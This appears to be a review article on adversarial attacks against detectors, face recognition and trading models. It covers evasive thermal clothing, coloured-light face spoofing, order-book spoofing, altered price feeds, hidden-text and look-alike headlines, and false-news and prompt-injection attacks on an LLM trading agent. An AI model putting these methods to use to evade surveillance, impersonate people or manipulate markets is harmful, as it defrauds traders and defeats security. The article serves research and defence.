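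A thermal camera may not pick up an ordinary printed pattern. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead fixed small squares of insulating material inside a coat. The squares look dark in a thermal image, while the coat looks normal to the eye. A program used a three-dimensional model of a clothed person to arrange the squares so that the detector YOLOv9 would miss the wearer from every side.

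Volunteers wore the coat, ordinary clothes, or a different coat with randomly placed squares, and turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. Sampling 100 videos at three frames a second gave 6,000 images. The researchers counted a success whenever the detector failed to find an annotated person at a confidence threshold of 0.7.

| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
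| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares placed by the program | 80.1% | 76.9% |

This is the best-controlled physical test of the group. Random squares account for a rise of 15 to 19 percentage points, and the arrangement adds about 54 more, both indoors and outdoors.

The rates are still per image. At that sampling rate, someone in view for ten seconds would appear in 30 images. If the misses were independent, the chance of escaping detection in all 30 would be about 0.1%. The real chance is higher if the detections cluster in a few videos, but Zhu and colleagues do not report how many videos contained no detections. At 5 metres, they found success rates above 77% at every angle tested, so the remaining detections did not all come from one bad angle that a wearer could learn to avoid.

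The attack's success rate fell quickly beyond 8 metres. It dropped to 61% when standing volunteers crossed their arms over the pattern, and the researchers expect the attack to work less well in weather above 30°C, when the squares approach body temperature. The attack also worked much better when the attacker knew which detector was in use. The coat made for YOLOv9 fooled DINO, which has a different design, in only 19% of physical tests. A coat optimised against three other detectors at once raised that to 57%.

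### Visible and thermal cameras together

A site with both visible and thermal cameras can raise an alert when either one finds a person, so an attacker has to fool both. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the PapMOT group, describes a T-shirt designed to do this. The shirt looks plain black until the wearer switches on heating pads. The heat turns a dark dye transparent, which uncovers a coloured pattern for the visible camera, and the warm shape of the pads forms a second pattern for the thermal camera. The full change takes 50 seconds.

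According to the abstract, the success rate in real surveillance settings is above 80%. As evidence, the main text shows example frames from a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street, but it doesn't give the number of physical trials. The measured rates come from patterns pasted onto stored pictures. On one thermal dataset they ranged from 80% to 89% across four detectors, and on one visible-light dataset they ranged from only 38% to 54%.

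The attack success rates against the detector YOLOv5 were 88.6% in thermal pictures and 49.9% in visible ones. If both rates held for the same people at one site, both cameras would miss between 38.5% and 49.9% of them, since the share missed by both can't exceed the lower rate. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different sets of pictures.

Long and colleagues found that the shirt worked up to 30 metres away and at viewing angles within 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible-light camera detected the wearer again, but the thermal camera still did not. If the limit means 35 degrees to either side, two cameras whose lines of sight to the wearer differ by more than 70 degrees cannot both be within the working angle of the same pattern.

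*CDUPatch* (2025) uses a simpler method without heaters and tests it on vehicles rather than people. Colours absorb sunlight differently, so they reach different temperatures. The researchers photographed printed colour charts with visible-light and infrared cameras, then trained a small network to predict how each colour would look in infrared. They used its predictions to optimise one pattern for both cameras. In their own drone pictures, the pattern hid 69% of vehicles from YOLOv5 in visible light and 74% in infrared. Without the predictions, the infrared figure was 21%.

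Patterns made for one detector kept much of their effect on others, with success rates of 45–57% compared with 58–70% on the original target. In physical examples filmed from drones, boards on car roofs worked from 10 to 100 metres away, but they were 1.2 metres wide, too large for a person to wear discreetly. The method also needs sunshine to heat the colours by different amounts, so it would presumably weaken at night, when operators rely on thermal cameras most.

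### Watchlists and the people who check them

Police live facial recognition adds a matching stage after face detection. A camera on a van or post films passers-by, and software turns each detected face into a string of numbers, which it compares with those of people on a watchlist. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. One clear frame can be enough for a match, so someone trying to avoid one has to hide their face the whole time they are in view.

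A real camera system misses some people even without an attack. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the face recognition software used by the Metropolitan Police in London and by South Wales Police. At the setting the laboratory examined, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist who walked past. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it falsely flagged about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on it.

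Figures from daily use cover only false alerts. The Metropolitan Police counted 10 among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. It has no matching count of misses, because the software raises no alert when it overlooks a wanted person. A successful evasion would also go unrecorded, so the lack of recorded evasions is not evidence that nobody has managed one.

Officers beside the cameras can also notice attempts at evasion that the software misses. During a 2019 trial in Romford, east London, police stopped a man who had covered his face as he approached, and fined him £90 after an argument. A conspicuous patch could attract the same attention, even if it always fooled the detector.

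### Coloured light at an unattended door

Many doors with face recognition have no guard to notice anything odd. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, tested such a case with AdvColor, an attack in which someone holds a printed photograph of an authorised person up to an access camera under coloured light. The attacker wants to be recognised as that person rather than to hide. The photograph must pass an anti-spoofing model, then an image-quality check, and finally the comparison with the stored face.

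A search program adjusts the strengths of red, green and blue light to find a colour that makes the anti-spoofing model accept the photograph. The only feedback it receives is the model's verdict, "genuine" or "fake". In the laboratory, 7% of the printed photographs fooled the anti-spoofing model under normal light. Under coloured light and the best conditions, 96% did, and the attack got through the whole system 88% of the time. The lamp and tripod cost less than $38.

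The experiment was easier than attacking a real door. The researchers took the pictures with a phone and fed them to the models on a computer. Finding a colour that would keep working when the angle and brightness changed took an average of 24,315 queries, and a door that locks after a few failures would never allow that many. The paper's other average, 34 queries, is for a version that ignores those changes. An attacker could avoid the search by reusing a colour known to work. The best colour, at a good angle, passed the whole system 87% of the time, but it fooled a second anti-spoofing model in only 31.6% of cases.

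Two commercial anti-spoofing models resisted the attack much better than the laboratory model. Across 500 photographs in randomly chosen colours, the attack fooled one 10.6% of the time and the other 3.2%. This was partly because the companies' systems required the area around the face to be visible, which exposed the edge of the paper, and partly because one of them often rejected pictures taken in coloured light. Cao and colleagues could not optimise the colours for these models, so an attacker who could might succeed more often.

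They also surveyed people working in industry about which attacks worried them. Of the respondents, 78% thought attacks with visible changes were more harmful in practice than nearly invisible ones, and 98% thought they were easier to carry out. All agreed that cheap equipment was a main factor in how threatening an attack is. Half said that customers had already reported problems with visible attacks.

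The survey is weak evidence for those numbers. The text gives 40 respondents, but the table of their ages and jobs adds up to 50. The percentages fit 50 better, since 78% and 98% of 40 are not whole numbers. Respondents came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and their knowledge of adversarial attacks was self-reported. Before rating each attack, including AdvColor, they read a description of it and its performance. Their answers plausibly describe what practitioners fear, but they don't document actual incidents.

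### Masks, hats and other routes

Someone who wants to avoid a camera cares just as much about low cost, and the cheapest options need no computation. An ordinary mask with a hat or sunglasses hides much of what a recognition system compares. It works from several angles, and the wearer doesn't need to know which software is running. It may not stop a detector from finding the face, although Yang and colleagues showed with a random-noise patch that covering part of a face helps. A mask does nothing against person detection or thermal cameras, and it would draw questions in a bank or at an airport gate.

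People can sometimes avoid every layer of the system. British police normally put up signs around live facial recognition and announce deployments in advance, so a person who wants to avoid the cameras can often take a different street. Inside a building with fixed cameras, there may be no way around them, but an intruder might follow an employee through a door or come in as a visitor.

An adversarial pattern helps an intruder only when software alone monitors the area, the distance and angle suit the pattern, and the intruder has been able to study or copy the detector. An unmanned perimeter at night best meets these conditions, so the thermal coat is more worrying than one might expect from its lower success rate.

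### Which defences have researchers tested?

Most tests have covered one defence at a time, on stored pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested nine defences against their thermal pattern, including blurring, masking parts of the image and programs that look for patches. The best was adversarial training, which lowered the attack's digital success rate from 86% to 75%. They trained the detector on one adversarial image for every nine clean ones, because a larger share reduced its accuracy on ordinary images by more than 10%.

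Existing defences did little better against coloured light. Cao and colleagues tested ten, and the eight that try to classify the picture correctly still misjudged 40–58% of coloured images. Adversarial training on the worst colours brought this down to 19%. But when the attacker searched for new colours against the improved model, the attack still passed the whole system 77% of the time, down from 94%. The search did need more queries, averaging over 33,000.

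Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining partial defences. A hardened detector can catch the simpler attacks, a tracker can flag a person who suddenly vanishes or changes identity, and disagreement between visible and thermal cameras can serve as a warning. Comparing the cameras would suit the heated T-shirt, whose wearer reappears to the visible camera beyond 30 metres but stays hidden from the thermal one. It would also produce false warnings, because fog, darkness and hot weather make the two sensors disagree even when there is no attack. The review reports no measurements of how such a combination performs or how many of its warnings would be false.

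## How can false orders and prices mislead a stock-prediction model?

A numerical prediction model forecasts a stock's price, or just whether it will rise or fall. Its inputs are past prices, the number of shares traded and often the order book, which is an exchange's list of buy and sell orders waiting to be filled. Some models also use news, which an attacker can falsify by other means.

Over a few seconds, the order book is often the most useful of these inputs. A bid is an offer to buy up to a stated price, and an ask is an offer to sell down to a stated price. While the highest bid is below the lowest ask, nothing trades and the orders wait. If far more shares are waiting on one side, the price tends to move away from that side. Traders measure this with the imbalance signal, where $B$ is the number of shares bid for and $A$ the number on offer:

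$$I = \frac{B - A}{B + A}$$

If traders bid for 400 shares and offer 600 for sale, the signal is $-200/1000 = -0.2$, which suggests a fall. If someone then bids for another 300, the signal becomes $100/1300$, or about $+0.08$, which suggests a rise, even though nobody has bought or sold a share.

Any trader can change a stock-prediction model's input by placing orders. As Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, the exchange publishes an attacker's orders along with all the others, and the victim's model gets the same data as everyone else. The change therefore reaches the model intact, unlike a printed pattern, which a camera can distort.

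### What a false order costs

The attacker's main risk is that somebody fills the false order. Suppose the attacker wants to sell 100 shares, and a false bid for 300 shares raises the sale price by one cent per share, a gain of $1. If another trader fills the bid and the attacker has to resell the 300 shares at a loss of one cent each, the attacker loses $3. Assuming that the first sale goes through either way, the scheme makes money on average only if the false bid is filled less than a third of the time.

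Spoofers, who place orders they intend to cancel, therefore rarely put them at the best price. Fabre and Challet (2025) explain in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* that spoofers place these orders deeper in the book, where a trade is less likely, and adjust the distance to get as much influence as they can for the risk. A signal that uses only the best prices will miss these orders, so some models use a weighted sum of the orders at several price levels. If the false bid in the example sits at a level with a weight of 0.5, its 300 shares count as 150 and the signal stays negative, at about $-0.04$. The attacker would need to bid for more than 400 shares to make it positive. However, Fabre and Challet cite a study whose estimated weights did not decrease with distance from the best price, so deeper orders don't always count for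 less.

The attacker also doesn't know what the market will do next, and a perturbation computed for one minute's data may be useless by the time it is ready. Regulated exchanges watch for suspicious orders, too. These limits affect someone who trades on the exchange differently from someone who has broken into a victim's data feed, so the two attacks need to be considered separately.

### Attacks made with real orders

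Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019, recorded every hundredth of a second. They reduced each snapshot to one number, the average of the ten best bid and ten best ask prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price. They then trained a linear model, a feed-forward neural network and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences) to predict from 60 seconds of these averages whether the average would rise, fall or stay about level ten seconds later. The best model was right 37.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Profitable models of this kind typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

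The attacker could add orders for whole numbers of shares at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. A simulation kept each order in the book until any trade took place at its price, then treated it as filled. This let the attack program calculate how an early order would affect all the model's later inputs, and use the gradient to adjust the orders towards a wrong prediction. The program stopped when the prediction changed or when the orders would have needed more than $100,000 of capital.

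| Stock and model | Accuracy on the real book | Change with random orders | Change with the attack | Average capital for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | −0.3 points | −18.0 points | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | −3.4 points | −29.3 points | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 points | −14.6 points | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | −1.3 points | −8.1 points | $49,556 |

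The random orders had a budget of more than $2 million, so the damage came from how the orders were arranged, not their size. On the Ford models, successful attacks added at most 0.4% to the shares in the book. They cost less than $1 on average, before fees, because few of the orders were filled and prices rose about as often as they fell. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much, so each added share changed the average by a larger amount.

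These figures come from a test of the models' weaknesses, and no trader could reproduce them. The program had full access to the model and, before placing its first order, had the correct answer and the data for the whole minute. A trader who already knew where the price was going would not need to mislead the model.

Goldblum and colleagues tried universal perturbations, which are fixed sequences of orders prepared from old data and designed to produce a chosen prediction. A sequence built on the feed-forward model for Ford, totaling 0.8% of the shares in the order book, fooled that model 36% of the time, the LSTM 40% of the time and the linear model 12% of the time. The sequences alternate between the two sides of the book to create a brief dip or peak in the average, after which the models predict a return to normal.

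That success rate covers only inputs that the victim had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the target class. The models got nearly two-thirds of all inputs wrong even without an attack, so the effect on a firm's overall trading could be quite different. The fixed sequences also lack a random-order control. Because the simulation replays a historical book, no other trader reacts to the attacker's orders, as many would in a real market.

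Miot (2021), in *Adversarial trading*, built a simulated market whose participants do react, with 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who always offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference. The market maker moved its prices up or down according to the imbalance between buy and sell orders across the whole order book. The attacker couldn't see this rule, so it trained a substitute model on the public order book to predict the next price move, with a precision of about 70%. It then used the fast gradient sign method to choose whether to place a buy or sell order at each of 20 price levels. Each order was for one unit, while the levels nearest the best price held 16 to 19 units.

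Over a million trading rounds, the attack cut the market maker's average profit to 67% of its normal level, while a trader placing the same kind of orders at random cut it to 71%. The medians were 92% and 95%. Most of the harm therefore came from the extra orders themselves, and optimising them added little. The attack worked as sabotage, but it transferred money to bystanders. The attacker lost about 50,000 units of currency per simulation on average, while the investors' average loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000.

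Neither study shows a profitable attack. Goldblum and colleagues measured wrong predictions but did not connect them to trades. In Miot's market, wrong predictions did lead to trades, but the attacker spent money to cause the damage.

### Ordinary spoofing

A spoofer can exploit the same weakness without a substitute model or a gradient. They only have to assume that others react to the balance of buy and sell orders. In the simplest form of spoofing, they place large orders on one side of the book, wait for the price to respond, trade on the other side and cancel the large orders. In layering, a variant, they spread the false orders over several price levels.

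*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested the simple method in a simulated market with 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from order-book imbalance. Spoofing harmed the fast traders, and the harm grew with the size of the false orders up to a limit. Placing the orders anywhere from three to eight levels deep made no difference. The experiment also included an honest version of the spoofer that traded the same way but without the false orders.

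Unlike the attacker in Miot's market, a spoofer can expect to make money. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) describes an earlier model, calibrated to market data, in which spoofing considerably increased what a trader earned from selling off a position. It also cites a simulation in which a trader seeking the fastest growth always used spoofing or similar probing orders unless the market imposed extra costs or fines. If these results hold in real markets, the law is the main deterrent to spoofing.

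In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing, which it defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone fills it. The ban covers futures and similar contracts. For shares, the authorities rely on older, more general laws against fraud and manipulation. Cancelling an order is legal and extremely common, so a prosecutor has to prove what the trader intended when placing the order.

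In August 2022, a federal jury in Chicago found Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, former precious-metals traders at JPMorgan, guilty of spoofing, fraud and attempted price manipulation. A year later, the judge sentenced Smith to two years in prison and Nowak to a year and a day. The bank had agreed in 2020 to pay $920 million over spoofing in metals and US government debt.

Optimised orders might be harder to prosecute. Miot's attacker cancels its unfilled orders after every round, much as a spoofer does. Goldblum and colleagues' attacker leaves its orders in place and accepts any trades that result, so a ban that depends on the intent to cancel may not apply. General laws against manipulation could still apply if prosecutors proved that the orders were meant to deceive. The orders might also be harder to detect. Goldblum and colleagues show one successful attack that was too small for a person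 to notice, at the edges of the order book, where spoofers also tend to place their orders.

### Attacks that need control of the data

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can alter prices on their way to the victim. This could be a hacker who intercepts one firm's feed, a dishonest broker, or someone who has broken into a broker's systems. The attacker places no orders, so they don't risk having one filled, and no exchange sees anything unusual. But the access they need would normally involve a crime.

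The researchers used one-minute prices of large American companies from September 2017 to February 2018. Their three neural networks each predicted whether a price would be higher or lower five minutes later. Each prediction used 25 minutes of data, which a program condensed into 17 numbers such as recent returns and trends. The networks were right about two-thirds of the time. A program then used 120 samples from three days in January to search for one small sequence of price changes that would make a model predict a rise whenever the attacker added it to the prices. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or less than four cents on a $141 share.

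Across five stocks and six later weeks, the models predicted a rise for more than 92% of the altered inputs on average. Random changes of the same size moved that share by no more than two percentage points. The 92% sounds more dramatic than it is, because the test sets contained equal numbers of rises and falls, so a model without any bias would predict a rise about half the time. A better measure is how often the attack changed a prediction. In a test on 15 stocks in three price ranges, this figure was 40–44%, compared with 16–18% for random changes. (The paper defines it as the share of misclassified inputs, but that can't be right, since the models already misclassified about a third of the unaltered ones.)

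The fixed sequence works reasonably well even though the future is unknown. It kept working for weeks. Its results were weakest between 2 and 8 February 2018, when share prices fell sharply and a rise was presumably harder to fake.

Sequences built for one of the three networks also made the others predict a rise 93–95% of the time. This is weak evidence about an unknown trading system, because all three networks used the same training data and the same code to condense it. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that the sequences probably transferred because of this shared code. They note that inexperienced traders often copy the same few open-source programs, so one perturbation might work on many of their systems. A firm with its own private software would be a harder target.

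In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that predicts a range of possible prices and their probabilities. The model uses 241 daily prices of an S&P 500 company's stock to forecast the next ten. For each of those ten days, it produces a mean, $\mu$, and a spread, $\sigma$. It then draws a random price from that distribution and treats it as the real price when predicting the next day. The forecast is an average over thousands of such paths.

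To attack it, a program needs to know how a small change in the inputs would shift that average, but the random draws get in the way of the gradient. The solution is to write each drawn price as

$$y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is a random number that doesn't depend on the inputs. Once the program has drawn the $\eta_i$, it can hold them fixed and compute the gradient along each path as for any other network.

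Dang-Nhu and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation as the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes in price. At a limit of 0.1, which allows a change of about 0.6% in all 241 prices, the attack turned a "buy" or "uncertain" into a "sell", or the reverse, roughly 80% of the time. They also tested a trading strategy that bought the ten shares with the best forecasts and bet against the ten with the worst. Without an attack, it gained about 1% over ten days. A limit of 0.016, which allows a change of 1.6% in one price or 0.16% in each of a hundred, was enough to turn that gain into a loss.

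The trading result depends on advantages that no real attacker would have. To reverse the forecasts, the program used the shares' actual later prices, and it altered the price history of every share in the test. Dang-Nhu and colleagues present the attack as a model of manipulation by buying and selling, but they changed past prices directly and simulated no trades. Trading cannot change past prices, so in practice this attack also needs control of the data. The prices date from the 1990s, which the researchers chose partly because strategies of this kind were exceptionally profitable then.

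### Forecasters since 2025

Newer forecasting models are no safer. In *Targeted Manipulation*, Luszczynski (2025) attacked N-HiTS, a network that analyses a series at several time scales at once. He trained it on 360 American stocks over the decade to May 2025. The model used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20, with an average error of 3.5%.

Most earlier attacks try to make a forecast as wrong as possible or to shift it up or down, which leaves its trend largely unchanged. Luszczynski aimed at the trend itself. At each step the attack computes the slope of the forecast, $m$, and reduces

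$$c\,e^{-t\,d\,m},$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for a rising forecast and $-1$ for a falling one, and $c$ and $d$ are constants that set the strength. The expression is large when the forecast slopes the wrong way and shrinks as it tilts in the chosen direction. In one version the slope depends only on the first and last forecast days, which hides the change better. The other uses the line of best fit through all 20 days and can turn around a whole trend. According to the abstract, the attacks could double the slope of the forecast.

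These attacks require full knowledge of the model. Luszczynski suggests that malware could provide it, and describes a sample program hidden in the software library that runs the model. An attacker with that much control could also replace the forecast itself, though altered inputs might leave fewer traces.

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters that developers train on data from many fields, so that users can apply them to a new series without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, using the versions their developers had released. If a trading firm runs such a model unchanged, an attacker can download the same model instead of guessing at a substitute.

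Some models were much more vulnerable than others. An attacker with full access could raise the error of Google's TimesFM by 15 to 49 times its original value, depending on the dataset, and that of UniTS by 0.06 to 1.5 times. An attacker who could only send inputs and read the forecasts raised the error of TimesFM by one to four times and hardly affected UniTS. The latest points in a series were the most vulnerable, which would help someone who can alter a live feed but not the stored history. Giving the models more history improved their normal forecasts but also helped the attacker. When half of the input could be changed, extending the input from 128 to 512 points increased the error under attack more than sevenfold.

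The eight datasets covered electricity, weather, traffic, sales and similar subjects, which have regular patterns that share prices mostly lack. No dataset contained share prices. The perturbations also weren't always subtle, since the limit on each change ranged from a quarter of the input's variance to all of it. That is much looser than the limit of 0.02% of the price in the study by Nehemya and colleagues. The models may rank the same way on financial data, but the size of their errors will probably differ.

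### Why the defences fell short

Nehemya and colleagues tested two defences under conditions that heavily favoured the defender, who knew the exact perturbation and how often it occurred. They first trained two detectors to pick out altered data. The simpler one failed, while the other, a neural network, caught more of the attacks but raised many false alarms. Both detectors got worse as the weeks passed. The researchers suspect that detecting altered prices requires modelling normal ones, which is nearly as hard as predicting them. Running a detector also takes time, which a fast trader may not have.

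Luszczynski's attacks reduced a neural network's accuracy at telling real price series from altered ones to 57%, which is little better than guessing if half of the series are real.

The second defence was adversarial training. When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the share of attacked inputs for which the model predicted a rise fell from over 90% to about 70%. Since 50% would be ideal in these tests, this removed about half of the effect. However, the model's accuracy on honest data dropped from almost 70% to just under 60%, which cut its advantage over guessing by about half. A trading model depends on that small advantage to make money, whereas an image classifier can lose a few points of accuracy and still be useful.

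Some models only appear to resist attack. In the study by Goldblum and colleagues, the LSTM lost less accuracy on Ford stock than the other two models when the attacker used its gradient. But fixed sequences built on other models fooled it most often, so its gradient was probably a poor guide for the attacker. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that TimeMoE held up well against the gradient attack but did worse on most datasets against an attack that needed only its forecasts. They attribute the robustness of UniTS to its training on several tasks at once, but they didn't test that explanation or any defence.

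Against false orders, an exchange can look for the spoofing itself. Fabre and Challet trained a network on orders for Bitcoin and Ether on the exchange Coinbase to predict how each new order would move the price over the next second. From this they calculated whether a spoofer could have profited from the order. The method is fast enough for live use and needs no examples of proven spoofing. It flagged 31% of large orders as capable of moving the market in this way. Many of these were presumably honest, since a large order moves the price whatever its owner intends, so an investigator would still need evidence of intent. (The abstract dates the orders to December 2024, but the description of the data gives December 2022.)

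Nehemya and colleagues propose guarding against altered feeds by buying the same data from several brokers and discarding prices that don't match, but they did not test this. The check would expose an attacker who controls only one source. But it costs more, and unaltered feeds also differ slightly because of delays and errors, so a change of only a few cents could be hard to detect. Regulators could compare the feeds afterwards, when speed no longer matters, but the trades would already have gone through. The check also wouldn't catch malware like Luszczynski's, which changes the prices after they arrive.

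## How can altered or false news mislead a trading model?

A simple news-trading model scores each headline's sentiment from strongly negative to strongly positive and trades when the score passes a threshold. An LLM agent reads the text and returns an order. An attacker can reword a true statement so that the model interprets it differently, add characters or clauses that human readers can't see, or publish a falsehood. The first two methods rely on the model reading the text differently from a person, whereas a falsehood could fool both.

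### Rewording true text

Companies already reword their filings in mild, legal ways. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that programs downloaded companies' annual and quarterly reports 360,861 times in 2003 and about 165 million times in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more automated readers made their filings easier for programs to process and toned down language that algorithms classify as negative.

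Such companies might simply prefer cheerful language, so the researchers looked at how tone changed when new tools for analyzing text appeared. In 2011 the economists Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, and in 2018 the language model BERT became available. The timing of the drop in negative tone supported the link with machine readership. According to Jiang's abstract for a talk on the study, companies avoided words that algorithms count as negative more than words that only dictionaries for human readers count as negative.

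This is evidence that companies adapt to automated readers, but not that traders who use those readers lose money. Choosing more favorable words is generally lawful as long as the filing doesn't mislead investors about anything important. Cao, Jiang and colleagues still warn that the same feedback could lead to manipulation.

In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that used past prices and Twitter posts to predict whether a stock would rise or fall. Because a Twitter user can't edit somebody else's post but can quote it with altered wording, the attack left the genuine post in place and added a near-copy to the model's input. A program chose which word to change in the copy.

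The program has to choose which posts to copy, which words to change and which near-synonyms to use. It represents these choices as lists of zeros and ones, called $m$, $z$ and $u$, and searches for

$$\min_{m,z,u}\; \mathcal{L}\big(c'(m,z,u)\cup c\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i m_i \le b_s, \quad \sum_j z_{ij} \le b_w .$$

Here $c$ is the set of genuine posts and $c'$ is the set of altered copies. The attack loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the prediction moves towards the wrong answer, $b_s$ limits the number of copied posts, and $b_w$ limits the number of changed words in each. Xie and colleagues let the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 during the search so that gradient steps are possible.

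With one copied post and one changed word, the attack reversed 12–20% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 5–12% for random changes. Allowing more copied posts and changed words made the attack only slightly more effective. In a simulation that started with $10,000, the attack cost an investor an extra $3,200 over about two years. The paper calculates this as the difference between 75% and 43% of the starting capital. If those percentages are the portfolio's final values, as their scale suggests, the strategy lost a quarter of its money even without an attack.

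The attack is white-box because its search uses gradients from the victim's model. But Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, says in IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* that an attacker doesn't need access to an investor's model or data. That would be true if posts altered to fool a substitute model also often fooled the investor's model, but the paper leaves black-box attacks for later work. The new word may also look wrong to a person, as in the paper's example, where it turns an ordinary phrase into nonsense.

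### Text that people cannot see

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested two ways to alter a headline without changing its appearance. One replaces letters in a company's name with look-alikes from the Cyrillic alphabet, so that the trading program can't match the headline to a stock. The other adds a negative clause to the web page's code and uses formatting to keep it off the screen, but a program that reads the code still picks it up.

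Their simulated trader started with $1 million and traded ten large American stocks. A neural network forecast prices, and FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scored the sentiment of headlines. The program averaged each stock's sentiment scores over seven days, combined the average with the price forecast and traded when the market next opened. From February 2024 to April 2025 it gained 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that ignored the news.

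The attacker could alter headlines about one stock on one day. Rizvani and colleagues simulated this attack for every stock on every day, about 8,000 runs.

| | Look-alike letters | Hidden clause |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the headline | 99.1% matched to no stock | 65.6% reversed in sentiment |
| Average change in 14-month return | −3.7 points | −3.2 points |
| Worst case | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

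The abstract presents the 17.7 points as a possible loss of annual return, but the figure covers all 14 months and is the single worst case, from altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. The attack could also backfire, as when look-alike letters in Nvidia headlines the following day raised the return by 4.6 points.

Even the average effects are surprisingly large. The look-alike letters only remove one day's news about one stock, which makes up a seventh of each sentiment average it enters. Using all the news for 14 months raised the return by 11.3 points, yet losing this small part of it supposedly lowered the return by 3.7 points. Rizvani and colleagues explain that one changed decision shifts money between stocks and so affects all later trades. If so, almost any small change might have a large effect, and if the original run was lucky, most changes would lower the return. The researchers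 don't report a comparison with random changes, which could show whether that happened here.

The researchers also tried nine other models. The look-alike letters reduced the share of headlines that FinBERT matched correctly from 90% to 1%. For GPT-5 the share fell from 94.5% to 50%, and for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, it fell only from 97% to 88%. Without an attack, however, the trader earned 16.8% with o3 and 19.2% with FinBERT.

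Getting an altered headline to a trading model is harder than fooling the model with it. The attacker has to write the headline, break into the publisher's system or intercept the feed. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, and 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could lead an AI system into a bad trade. But 16 said data vendors such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their models use, and the researchers consider tampering inside a vendor unlikely. Traders who collect headlines from websites themselves are more exposed. Of four common programs for doing this, three kept the hidden text and none corrected the look-alike letters.

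Software can detect both tricks. The researchers' filter, which turns Cyrillic look-alikes back into Latin letters, stopped that attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But an attacker could switch to other symbols, such as a vertical bar for a lower-case L, and a filter that replaced every bar would damage some genuine headlines. An operator can look for hidden clauses by comparing a page's code with what appears on the screen.

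### Publishing a falsehood

A false story in ordinary words leaves no such trace. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studied information injection by an attacker who doesn't know the agent's model or instructions and can only post on public channels that feed the agent's news.

The main agent was about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each of 15 American stocks, it received prices, technical indicators, its current position, its buying power and news, then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. It traded only in simulation, on historical prices.

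An attack succeeded if it changed either the action or the number of shares from the agent's baseline, the decision it made without the injected text. For a text $A$ and a stock $t$, the success rate over $R$ runs is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A,t)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}\big[(a_r,q_r)\ne(a_0,q_0)\big],$$

where $a_r$ and $q_r$ are the action and quantity in run $r$, and $a_0$ and $q_0$ are the baseline. The bracket counts as 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match. A success therefore need not cost the victim anything, or even move the trade in the direction the attacker wanted. In 95% of successes the action itself changed. The researchers also ran the agent 150 times with no injected text, and its decision never changed, so random variation doesn't explain the results.

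The study includes 62 templates for false items and about 10,000 decisions. Its main comparison uses 25 of those templates and a set of prompt injections, totaling 6,750 decisions.

| Injected text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A concrete false event | 79.1% |
| An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators | 52.5% |
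| A vague claim that sentiment has shifted | 50.7% |
| **All information injection** | **61.7%** |
| **All prompt injection** | **13.8%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's task. The agent is instructed to act on news, so a false report gives it a reason to trade without breaking any rule, whereas a command to ignore its instructions conflicts with its goal.

The two groups overlap more than the table shows. The texts with selected indicators also contained an instruction to decide on those indicators alone. Without these texts, the average for information injection would be about 64%. A quarter of the prompt injections were attempts to misuse tools that this agent didn't have, and excluding them raises the prompt-injection rate to 16%. Neither correction changes the conclusion for this agent.

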